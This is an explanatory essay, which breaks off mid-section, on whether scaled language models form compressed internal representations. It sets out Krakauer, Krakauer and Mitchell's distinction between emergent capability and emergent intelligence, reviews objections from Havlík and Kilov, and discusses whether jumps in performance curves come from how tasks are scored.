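# Emergent abilities and emergent intelligence in large language models: whether scaled models form compressed internal representations

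## Background: language models, representations and four meanings of compression

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Larger models have repeatedly succeeded at tasks on which smaller ones failed, and machine-learning researchers call these successes emergent abilities. The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where it has a stricter meaning. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes keeping that stricter meaning and using the word only when a network both succeeds at a task and has formed a new, simplified internal description that accounts for the success. The paper suggests that some tasks may need only a larger network ("more is more"), while others may need a qualitative change in the network's internal structure ("more is different"). No theory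 yet predicts which tasks belong to which group.

When a larger network gains an ability that a smaller one lacked, it may have learned one short, general procedure for the task, or training may only have added more special-purpose procedures to those the smaller network had. Both could produce the same test score, but we would expect them to perform differently on problems unlike the training data. Which one the network has also bears on whether it has what Krakauer and colleagues call emergent intelligence, the use of a few internal representations to solve a broad range of problems.

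### How a language model works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, of which large models have billions. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the next token in an existing text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its explainer on emergence that programmers specify only this learning procedure. For example, trained models reproduce the fact that apples grow on trees, although nobody entered it.

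A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce an output. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, the transformer. Each token corresponds to a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. A final step turns the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. An internal representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that later layers can use.

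"Scale" refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. Developers usually increase all three together. As they do, the model's prediction of text improves smoothly and predictably, but CSET notes that performance on individual tasks improves less smoothly. The usual example is adding three-digit numbers, a task that also illustrates what a short general procedure would be.

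### Coarse-graining and screening off

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a complete description would list the position and velocity of each. An engineer does not need that list to predict that halving the air's volume with a piston will double its pressure if the temperature stays the same. Pressure and temperature are coarse-grained variables, meaning that each summarises an enormous number of detailed ones.

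Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes coarse-graining as a many-to-one map. Countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature, and the map earns its place if the summary still predicts after most of the detail has gone. For temperature the map is an average:

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

Here m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds and N is the number of molecules, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. The bracket gives the size of the fluctuations, which is 10 per cent for 100 molecules, making temperature a rough guide at best, and one part in a hundred billion for 10²² molecules. An effective theory is a set of rules that predict a system from its coarse-grained variables alone, as the gas laws do.

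A summary screens off the details when, for someone who already knows the summary, the details add nothing to the prediction:

P(future | summary, details) = P(future | summary)

*Software in the natural world* (2024) calls a requirement of this kind "information closure", meaning that microscopic events don't help predict a large-scale process beyond what the process itself supplies. Whether the condition holds depends on what is being predicted. Once a gas's temperature and volume are known, information about individual molecules doesn't improve a prediction of next minute's pressure, but it is essential for predicting the position of one chosen molecule. A summary that keeps every detail trivially satisfies the condition, so a useful coarse-graining must also be small. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues ask for a small set of internal variables that predict the model's behaviour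 and make the details of its parameters and activations redundant.

### Addition by table and by rule

One way to add two-digit numbers is to store every answer in a table. Each number has 100 possible values (00 to 99), so the table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A table for three-digit numbers has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries, and the smaller table is little help in filling it.

The other way is the column rule that children learn at school. It also needs a table, but a small one. For each pair of digits and each carry from the right (0 or 1), the table lists the digit to write and the carry to pass on. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, plus the instruction to start at the right and move one column left each time. For 478 + 256, the first lookup is 8, 6 and no carry, which gives 4 and a carry of 1. The next is 7, 5 and 1, which gives 3 and a carry of 1. The last is 4, 2 and 1,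 which gives 7, so the answer is 734. The same 200 entries work for numbers of any length.

The carry is a coarse-grained variable in the same sense as in the gas example. The tens and units digits of the two numbers can form 10,000 combinations, but they affect the hundreds column only through whether they produced a carry. Given that one bit and the two hundreds digits, the lower digits don't help predict the next digit written.

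The column rule is shorter than the full table only when it covers numbers with more than one digit. For one-digit numbers, the table has 100 entries and the rule has 200, so the table is better for anyone who will never add larger numbers. Intermediate mechanisms are also possible. A procedure could work through the numbers two digits at a time with a table of 20,000 entries, or it could combine many partial rules, such as one for sums that end in zero.

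The table and the rule give identical answers on every input the table covers, so no test restricted to those inputs can tell them apart. Sums from outside the table can, but a failure on them is ambiguous, because a network might apply a genuine carrying rule that its training had tied to two columns. This is why Krakauer and colleagues insist that outward behaviour cannot establish emergence in a trained system. In the limiting case they describe, training fits the system's internal variables one by one to the variables of the outside world, and no coarse-grained model forms.

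Real networks show the same gap between agreement on covered inputs and agreement elsewhere. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 image classifiers on small photographs, each from a different random starting point. They had shuffled the photographs' labels at random among ten classes, so there was no rule to learn and each network could only memorize. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, each became more and more confident while disagreeing more and more with the others. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

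These are image networks, and the ones that memorized were not quite lookup tables either. With training settings held fixed, a network needed to see each image fewer times as the training set grew. The number fell towards about 35 for random labels and about 10 for true labels. This happened even when the images were random pixels. So memorized items can affect how a network learns other items even if they share no rule, and faster learning from a larger training set does not prove that a rule exists.

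### Probes and interventions

If the network's answers cannot settle the matter, researchers have to look at its activations. One tool is a probe, which *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes as a smaller model, such as a linear classifier, trained to predict a label from a network's internal representations. To look for the carry, researchers could run the network on thousands of sums, record one layer's activations, and train a classifier to predict from them whether the lower digits produced a carry. If the classifier succeeds on new sums, that is evidence that the activations contain this information.

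When two numbers are added, the lower digits determine the carry, so a sufficiently flexible probe can calculate the carry from any layer that still holds those digits. A probe's success in reading the carry is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Simple probes reduce this risk, but they don't show whether the network ever uses the information they read.

A causal intervention addresses that question. The experimenter runs the network on 478 + 256, stops at the layer in question, replaces the activation pattern associated with a carry into the hundreds with the pattern associated with no carry, and lets the remaining layers finish. If those layers use the carry, the answer should change from 734 to 634, with the other two digits unchanged. If the answer remains 734, either the later layers did not use the pattern or the network has another way to reach the same result. If the output is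 nonsense, the change has probably damaged something else. The method is useful because it predicts a specific answer, whereas an edit that merely worsens performance gives little evidence of what the activations represented.

### Four things called compression

The column rule is a compressed version of the table of sums. But writers on language models use "compression" with at least four meanings, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

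Code-length compression shortens the encoding of text. A model that predicts text well can encode it in few bits, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) points out that the standard training objective is equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits per token. Every language model is in this sense a lossless compressor, because the code and the model together are enough to recover the text exactly.

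Information compression means that a representation discards part of the input. Conklin and colleagues compare it to an MP3 file, which drops frequencies that people cannot usually hear. Write X for the input, Z for the representation and Y for the output to be predicted. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how much the representation reveals about the input, and I(Y;Z) how much it reveals about the output. The information bottleneck, a theory of what a good representation is, favours representations that minimize

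I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets the price of losing something useful. Actual networks need not reach this ideal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that they may throw away relevant information and also keep information that has no bearing on the prediction.

Geometric compression means that the activations use few dimensions. A wire bent through a room extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. Cheng and colleagues estimated that text representations in OPT-6.7b, an open model whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, have an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten. Across datasets, intrinsic dimension correlated only moderately with code length (rank correlation 0.51), so the two measures are far from interchangeable.

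These estimates are in some doubt. Joshi and colleagues found that in 28 open models the estimated dimension rises through the early layers and falls in later ones, as earlier studies had also reported. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer if each layer stretches distances by no more than a bounded factor, a condition that nearly all designs in use meet. The common estimators must therefore be measuring something other than the true dimension, so "about ten dimensions" is not a count of the variables a model works with.

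Mechanism compression means that the procedure for solving a family of problems has a short description compared with a list of the answers. This distinguishes the column rule from the table. None of the other three kinds of compression guarantees it. For example, a network that has stored all the three-digit sums and a network that applies the column rule could both end their computation with a representation of only the sum, even though only the second network has mechanism compression.

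| Kind of compression | Quantity | Stored table | Column rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code length | Bits to encode the correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Information | What the final representation keeps of the two numbers | Their sum | Their sum |
| Geometric | Dimensions the final representation needs | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanism | Entries in the procedure | 1,000,000 | 200 |

The separation also occurs in working systems. For code length, the clearest case is the predictor in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), which works entirely by lookup. It searches a stored corpus for the longest passage that matches the end of the current text, and counts what came next. With 360 billion stored tokens, and after documents that overlapped heavily with the test text were removed, it gave the true next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases.

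Lookup alone makes a poor code because it assigns zero probability to continuations that don't appear in the stored text. But when Liu and colleagues mixed its predictions with those of neural models, perplexity, which rises and falls with code length, dropped by up to 73 per cent. This required an index of seven bytes per stored token, three and a half times the size of the corpus. The much larger predictor shortened the code for new text, but perplexity doesn't account for the predictor's size. A measure that added the size of the predictor to the length of the encoded text would include this increase.

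The evidence for the other two kinds comes from image classifiers. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) studied neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations for all images of a class shrink towards a single point late in training. With ten classes, this leaves ten points that span nine dimensions and retain almost nothing about an image except its class. This is drastic compression by both measures. Zhu and colleagues then replaced every label with a random one. Sufficiently large networks still memorized the whole training set, and their last-layer activations still collapsed. 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and almost no such list has a description appreciably shorter than itself, so no short mechanism can have produced those answers. The result concerns only the last layer and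 the training images, but many claims of compression in networks rest on this type of measurement.

Mechanism compression has no comparable measure. The parameter count does not show how long a procedure is, because a network with a billion parameters can contain a procedure with 200 entries. Researchers have to work out what the network computes to find the procedure's length.

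## The distinction between emergent capability and emergent intelligence, and the objections to it

Krakauer and colleagues make something close to mechanism compression a condition for using the word "emergence" at all. David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell work at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. They posted their paper as a preprint in June 2025, and *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published it in 2026. In the preprint, the argument has six steps:

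1. In the sciences, a system shows emergence when it reorganises in a way that permits a new, smaller description, which still predicts the system's behaviour and screens off the details.
2. The change need not be sudden, and it need not surprise anyone.
3. Good performance cannot show that a trained system has such a description, because training may have produced the performance by adjusting each part separately.
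4. A language model therefore has an emergent capability only if it succeeds at a task and a new coarse-grained representation inside the network is responsible.
5. Intelligence takes more than a collection of capabilities. It is the use of coarse-grained representations to solve a broad range of problems cheaply, with small modifications from one problem to the next.
6. Nobody has shown that language models do this.

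They conclude that language models have emergent capabilities at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven. Their argument and the objections to it are mostly about what these terms should mean.

### What Anderson meant by "different"

The argument starts from "More is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, which examined how symmetric laws stop being informative about large numbers of molecules. For example, the forces between water molecules have no preferred direction in space, and liquid water looks the same in every direction, but an ice crystal does not. To describe the crystal, a physicist needs variables such as the spacing and orientation of its lattice, which a single molecule does not have.

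The machine-learning researchers who defined emergent abilities also cite Anderson. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they take his idea to be that quantitative changes in a system can produce new behaviour. For Krakauer and colleagues, the change is in the variables and rules that predict the system. In their view, neither a high test score nor a sudden rise in one is enough to establish emergence. They give the example of a program that works only once someone adds the final control loop. Its performance jumps at that point, but the jump doesn't make the improvement emergent. Fluid dynamics, one of their standard cases of emergence, needs no jump. A physicist can follow water molecule by molecule or treat it as a continuous fluid, and the fluid description predicts the flow without reference to molecules.

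A physicist uses temperature to predict a gas, but the gas does not compute with its temperature. Krakauer and colleagues think the strongest evidence of emergence through compression in a language model would be that the model itself operates on the coarse-grained variables. A short description that only an outside observer uses could satisfy the definition from physics, but it would not be emergent intelligence, which requires the system to use the description itself.

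### The five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence: scaling, criticality, compression, novel bases and generalization. They say the term typically applies when a system meets at least some of them.

Scaling means that adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a shorter description. One sign of this is a break in a scaling law. Under such a law, a property of a system grows as a fixed power of its size, so the same exponent fits small and large systems. If the exponent changes above a certain size, that suggests the organisation has changed too.

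As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Some researchers have proposed it as an example of emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues reject it because ordinary linear regression can produce the same pattern. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's then-unpublished work on a convolutional network, a type common in image processing. At the peak of the error, the covariance spectrum of the weights, which lists how much variation lies along each direction, changed from an exponential to a scale-free form. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability because an internal change accompanied the change in performance. The label seems generous by their own standard, because a scale-free spectrum falls off more slowly than an exponential one, and it isn't obvious that the network needed fewer variables after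 the change.

Criticality is a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, that brings a new organisation. Water boils when a single number, its temperature, passes a threshold. A plot of language-model performance also has a single number on its horizontal axis, but that number stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of interdependent text, or both. A jump in performance could come from a reorganisation of the whole network or from something much more local, such as particular items in the added text.

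The compression condition requires a system to use internal compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently. They give OthelloGPT as a possible example. This network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to represent the board internally, but they think there is only weak evidence that it relies on this representation.

A novel basis is a small set of building blocks from which a system can construct everything it has to represent, as a screen mixes millions of colours from red, green and blue. The amount of each colour has its own meaning, and the amounts combine by a simple rule. An ordinary compressed file has neither property. Krakauer and colleagues say relatively little is known about whether language models contain such a basis.

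Generalization means that capabilities acquired on one task help with a different one. In the brain, for instance, groups of neurons that map space also process non-spatial information. The condition is hard to check in language models because researchers typically don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell whether a model is generalizing or recalling a similar example. But the preprint does count as evidence in the models' favour the finding that networks trained on language can extrapolate the future behaviour of numerical dynamical systems without further training.

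The five conditions are useful as a guide to where researchers might find evidence, but they are not a test. Krakauer and colleagues ask for "at least some" of them in one place and "one or more" in another, and they set no thresholds. Compression is one of the five conditions, but a compressed description that remains predictive is also the minimum they require for any claim of emergence.

### Why training makes emergence harder to claim

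Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" emergence to describe systems, such as gases and crystals, in which simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex structure. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, without any design, learning or selection for that effect. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems because they extract facts and rules from an environment that is already complex.

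Knowledge-in systems can be emergent. For example, each bird in a flock keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. The preprint also counts the error-correcting memory that forms in a network of simple threshold units as emergent. In every such case, it requires an account of both the local mechanism and the global property.

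They set a stricter standard for emergence in trained systems for several reasons. Training adjusts every parameter individually, so the system is not a mass of identical parts whose collective behaviour arises on its own. Training also aims at performance. All engineered systems screen off microscopic details, because a calculator that responded to the position of each electron would be useless, but people seldom call such behaviour emergent when a designer intended it.

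The language in the training text might describe the world more or less completely, reflect how people think, or serve in effect as a programming language that training uses to install functions in the network. Krakauer and colleagues find no definitive evidence for any of these possibilities. But they consider the case for emergence weaker the more information about the world the text contains, since the model could acquire its abilities by absorbing that information piece by piece.

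This is a good reason not to infer emergence from performance, but it doesn't rule emergence out. Next-token training rewards correct predictions without specifying how the network should compute them. If a network trained on written sums learned to use a carry, the carry would come from the sums in the text, but nobody would have designed the training to produce it. Its origin also doesn't affect whether it screens off the lower digits.

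### Calculators and the inverse-square law

Krakauer and colleagues use the calculator as their example of capability without intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient methods, such as series expansions and CORDIC, a procedure that computes trigonometric functions mostly by adding numbers and shifting their digits. Each method is far shorter than a table of its answers. But the calculator cannot draw an analogy between two of its methods or modify one of them to do something new.

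The contrasting example is the inverse-square law. A lamp that emits power P equally in all directions spreads it, at distance r, over a sphere of area 4πr². The intensity of the light is therefore

I = P / (4πr²)

so doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter. The same formula gives the intensity of sound from a small source in open air. For the gravitational force between two masses and the electric force between two charges, only the constant and the quantities on top change:

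F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

A student who understands the lamp already knows much of what the other three cases require. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", which means explaining a growing number of phenomena with a modest set of ideas, as opposed to "more with more", which means adding ideas as the phenomena multiply. They describe a gifted mathematician as an analogy-making system that is usually rather poor at calculation.

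The calculator is a less clear example than it looks, because CORDIC, in its general form, uses essentially the same loop to compute sines, logarithms and square roots. Changing one setting and a small table of constants switches it between families of functions, so one mechanism serves several tasks with small modifications. But engineers, rather than the calculator, devised those modifications. The example therefore supports requiring an intelligent system to do the adapting itself, in addition to requiring compression.

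### How far the verdict goes, and three questions

Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical that language models have emergent intelligence, but they call it unproven and do not claim to have refuted it. They see little reason to expect intelligence from systems trained to meet one benchmark after another. They also cite a finding by researchers at the AI company Anthropic that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. This finding is a reason for doubt, but a short description may exist that researchers have not found.

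The preprint's verdict on emergent capability is also cautious. Researchers have based claims of emergence on sharp improvements with scale, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal world models, all of which the preprint treats as provocative but incomplete evidence. Saying that language models have emergent capabilities "at best" leaves open whether they have even those.

Evidence about a network can support one part of the claim and leave the rest open, so it helps to split it into three questions:

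- **Existence:** does the network contain a coarse-grained representation, meaning a small set of variables that predicts its behaviour and screens off the details?
- **Use:** does the network rely on that representation to produce its answers?
- **Reuse:** does the same representation serve many different tasks?

The carry can illustrate all three. A probe that reads the carry from the activations is some evidence of existence, and an intervention that changes 734 to 634 is evidence of use. Adding times can test reuse. Minutes carry into hours at 60 instead of 100, so 45 minutes plus 30 minutes is 1 hour and 15 minutes. A network could apply its carry from ordinary sums with this one change, or it could have learned a separate procedure from timetables. To find out, an experimenter could record the carry pattern during an ordinary sum and insert it while the network adds two times that need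 no carry. If the answer goes up by exactly one hour, the two tasks probably share a representation.

A model has an emergent capability only if it contains a compressed internal representation and uses it, because the representation has to account for the model's success. Emergent intelligence also requires the model to reuse the representation across a broad range of problems, with few resources. Krakauer and colleagues don't specify how many problems make a broad range.

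### The case that these abilities are emergent in the ordinary sense

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that neural networks already show the kind of emergence that occurs in physics, chemistry and biology. He makes his case independently of Krakauer and colleagues. An artificial neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, so no single neuron can recognise a cat, but a trained network can, even in pictures it has never processed before. Havlík considers this ability emergent because it is spread across the network's weights and belongs to no identifiable part.

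His other main argument is that networks are unpredictable. He cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random values. He thinks a network's abilities can't be derived analytically from the behaviour of its individual neurons, so the only way to find out what it will learn is to train it. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used the term "weakly emergent" for systems like this, whose large-scale states follow from their small-scale rules but can be derived only by simulation.

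Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that the machine-learning definition relies too much on outward behaviour. If developers had only ever built large models, nobody would know that small models lacked certain abilities. There would be nothing to compare under this definition, but the abilities would still exist and have causes. He too wants a definition based on how information changes inside the network.

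The two criteria nevertheless differ. Havlík considers a network's abilities emergent because no shortcut leads to them from the behaviour of its parts, whereas Krakauer and colleagues consider a system emergent because there is a shortcut at the level of its coarse-grained variables. Both can be true of the same system. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a five-cell pattern called the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. It is hard to foresee the glider from the rules, but anyone who has watched one in open space can predict its path without tracking the cells. By contrast, the scrambling functions that protect stored passwords have no known shortcut at any level. Their designers tried to ensure that no summary of the input helps to predict the output. These functions plausibly meet Bedau's condition, but they have nothing like the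 effective theory that the preprint requires.

Memorization raises a similar problem. A large enough image classifier can memorize a training set whose labels are random. Recalling those labels is an ability of the whole network that no single neuron has, so it appears to count as emergent on Havlík's account, even though the labels follow no rule. His sense of the word therefore covers both the stored table and the column rule. CSET similarly says that all deep learning involves emergence in the complex-systems sense, because nobody can easily predict a network's internal properties from its parameters. That may be a good use of the word, but a property that all neural networks share can't distinguish between them. Some researchers use another criterion, synergy, which is information available only from several parts together.

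The result about tiny changes in the initial weights concerns differences between individual trained networks. If networks with different starting weights still acquire the same ability, the exact starting weights do not matter for that ability, and this robustness is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. For example, Attri and Guth's image classifiers disagreed little about new images when their training labels were true.

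### Kilov's objection from human expertise

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects to the definition of intelligence that requires a few compressed ideas to serve many problems. He argues, mainly using evidence from cognitive psychology, that most intelligent human activity would not meet this definition.

He begins with the experiments of Gick and Holyoak (1980). Participants had to find a way to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without damaging healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions to meet at the tumour. The participants had first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he divided his army into small groups that converged from several directions. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody said it was relevant, only 3 of 15 participants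 found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had recognised the analogy. A further experiment without hints had success rates of 35 to 43 per cent. But when the experimenters told participants to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent gave complete or partial solutions in another.

Hints don't always work this well. Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to solve a problem about planting a garden by finding a least common multiple. They then tried to solve problems with the same structure about arranging band members and packaging cookies. Even when the students knew which numbers matched, only 50 to 68 per cent succeeded.

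Kilov argues that experts' skills are also narrow, which weakens the case that experts are better candidates for emergent intelligence. Skill at one surgical procedure does not carry over even to closely related procedures, and neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chase and Simon (1973) found that chess experts' superior memory for positions largely disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Experts also had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes in bridge and to a new tax law in accounting.

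Kilov attributes this to the demands of high performance. He notes that Magnus Carlsen could beat him with any chess opening but has far fewer good choices against an equal, so the representations behind expert play have to become more specialised. Experts look flexible because they have encountered so many variations that they already have a separate routine for a case that seems new to an observer.

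He doesn't exempt scientific breakthroughs. On the theory he favours, creative people produce many ideas without reliable foresight of which are good, and then keep the few that succeed. A scientist with several unifying discoveries may simply be lucky, like someone who gets 15 or more heads in 20 coin tosses. (Kilov expects about 10 people in 10,000 to manage this. The correct figure is about 200, which if anything helps his point.)

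We call surgeons and chess masters intelligent even though, on this evidence, their skill is a mass of separate routines. He concludes that, to be consistent, we should also call a machine intelligent if it consists of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts".

One reply is that a capacity can be real even if people seldom use it. Gick and Holyoak's results support this, because most people could apply the general's solution once they knew it was relevant, but they usually failed to notice its relevance on their own. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as a general capacity for learning and solving problems, so a low rate of unprompted use doesn't show that the capacity is absent. The rate is also very uncertain. With 3 successes among 15 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 48 per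 cent.

But this reply does not explain all the failures, because a third to a half of Novick and Holyoak's students still failed when they did not have to notice the matching numbers. Kilov's explanation is that people need knowledge of the particular subject both to recognise an analogy and to carry it through. If the reply is right that failing without a hint doesn't count against people, it should not count against a language model that succeeds once it has a hint.

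Some evidence about human experts fits compression quite well. A code that shortens English text does not shorten random letters, because it exploits regularities that random letters lack. Similarly, chess experts who remember real positions much better than random ones have probably learned a compact way to encode real positions. This suggests that they have and use a coarse-grained representation, though it is doubtful that they can reuse it outside ordinary chess.

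The surgical evidence is weaker than Kilov suggests. Van Sickle and colleagues (2007) found no correlation between surgeons' experience and their performance on a virtual-reality simulator, and Park and colleagues (2007) found that simulator performance poorly predicted clinical performance. Surgical skill may be narrow, as Kilov says, but the simulators may also have been poor imitations of surgery. The argument about luck concerns how people arrive at unifying ideas, but emergent intelligence is about using them. Even if Newton had found the inverse-square law by chance, a student could still apply it to light.

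Krakauer and colleagues also have an everyday example that Kilov does not address. People successfully predict and explain one another's behaviour using concepts such as belief and desire, without knowing any neuroscience. If this "folk psychology" is as compact as it appears, much ordinary thought meets their standard. A defender of Kilov could answer that people rely on many learned scripts for particular social situations. To settle this, we would need evidence about how people make such predictions.

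Kilov concedes that people can learn to apply abstract concepts across domains, and he counts the inverse-square law as an instance of emergent intelligence. He also thinks the definition provides a clear yardstick and suggests useful tests, such as how many examples a system needs and how well it transfers what it has learned. He agrees that current language models function as vast assemblages of specialised patterns, and he says that his archipelago would lack emergent intelligence. His disagreement is therefore mainly about which systems deserve to be called intelligent. That is separate from whether language models contain shared, compressed representations, which can't be determined from evidence about surgeons and chess players.

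### Properties that the definition bundles together

The calculator has compression without much breadth, whereas Kilov's archipelago is broad but not compressed. Krakauer and colleagues' account of intelligence includes both properties, along with analogy, low energy use and ease of communication. A good human mathematician may have all of these, but a machine could have some without the others.

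Other definitions of intelligence have fewer requirements. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a commentary in *Nature* that defines general intelligence by breadth across domains and depth within them. The commentary concludes that language models already qualify. Like Krakauer and colleagues, it excludes the calculator, but it does so because a calculator is narrow. A large enough collection of calculators could therefore in principle pass its test and still fail theirs. Salvaggio rejects the commentary's conclusion, objecting that it is circular to evaluate a system with the same tests that engineers used to build it. This objection is similar to the concern about performance in trained systems.

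In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil defined superintelligence as flawless abstraction of the key features of data, followed by prediction wherever possible. His definition does not include energy or communication, and he says that humans cannot meet it.

Low energy use is probably the easiest property to separate from the others. The same network on a more efficient chip performs the same computation with less energy, so we can learn little about its representations from its electricity use. The number of steps is also an unreliable guide to compression. The table of three-digit sums gives the answer in one lookup, while the much shorter column rule takes three steps. A program that tries every possible solution can be a few lines long and still take years to finish. Krakauer and colleagues want intelligence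 to be both compact and fast, but there is sometimes a trade-off between the two.

Ease of communication depends partly on how a system can share what it has learned. Krakauer and colleagues point out that people teach mathematics with a few figures and symbols, not by sharing the strengths of the connections in their brains. Developers can copy a network's parameters exactly, so a network could have compact internal ideas that it never puts into words. It could also recite the column rule correctly while computing sums in some other way. People can also reorganise how they approach a task after a sentence of instruction, which the preprint treats as an important sign of understanding.

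Analogy is harder to separate from reuse. If a network uses the same carry mechanism to add ordinary numbers and times, it has in effect treated the two tasks as the same, whether or not it can describe the similarity. But the calculator example suggests that a system should also adapt its own rules to new problems. A network that developed a shared carry mechanism gradually, over millions of training examples, would reuse it for both tasks but might still be unable to adapt it as a pupil does when told that minutes carry at 60.

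## What performance curves show as models grow

The machine-learning sense of "emergent" comes from graphs of models' task scores against their size. On some of these graphs, the score stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about how much of the climb comes from the models and how much from the scoring, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Even a genuine jump would only be a change in outward behaviour, whereas Krakauer and colleagues say emergence requires a change inside the network.

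### The original curves

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that such an ability could not have been predicted by extending the trend among the smaller models. They gathered earlier results from five families of models and plotted each model as a point, with training computation on the horizontal axis. In most of these families, training computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Their main examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and a new problem, and the model continues the text without further training.

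The usual example is three-digit addition, with figures from OpenAI's GPT-3 models of 2020. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reported that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8 per cent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. The larger of these two is about 13 times the size of the smaller, and no GPT-3 model falls between them, so the results can't show how steeply accuracy rose.

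Wei and colleagues' other examples show that the size at which an ability appears can differ between models. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when its prompt contained one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the suggested change in architecture. But on 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues thought that better training data and differences in design might explain this.

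### Scoring whole answers and single tokens

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule can produce a jump from a smooth improvement. Suppose an answer has L tokens, a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the expected score is

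P(whole answer correct) = pᴸ

A graded alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. If the only errors are wrong tokens, its expected value is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The following table shows five hypothetical models in order of increasing size.

| Accuracy per token | Five-token answer fully correct | Twenty-token answer fully correct | Wrong tokens in five |
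| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

On the twenty-token task, the first two models appear to have no ability and the last appears to have mastered it, although accuracy per token rose steadily. A small test exaggerates the effect. The weakest model gets 3 per cent of the five-token answers right, but would score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time.

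The same calculation applies roughly to GPT-3. If every sum had a three-digit answer and the digits were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent for each digit. An 80-fold rise in the score would then need only a fourfold rise in accuracy per digit. The digits are not independent, because carries link them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that assuming independence reproduces the published curves fairly well.

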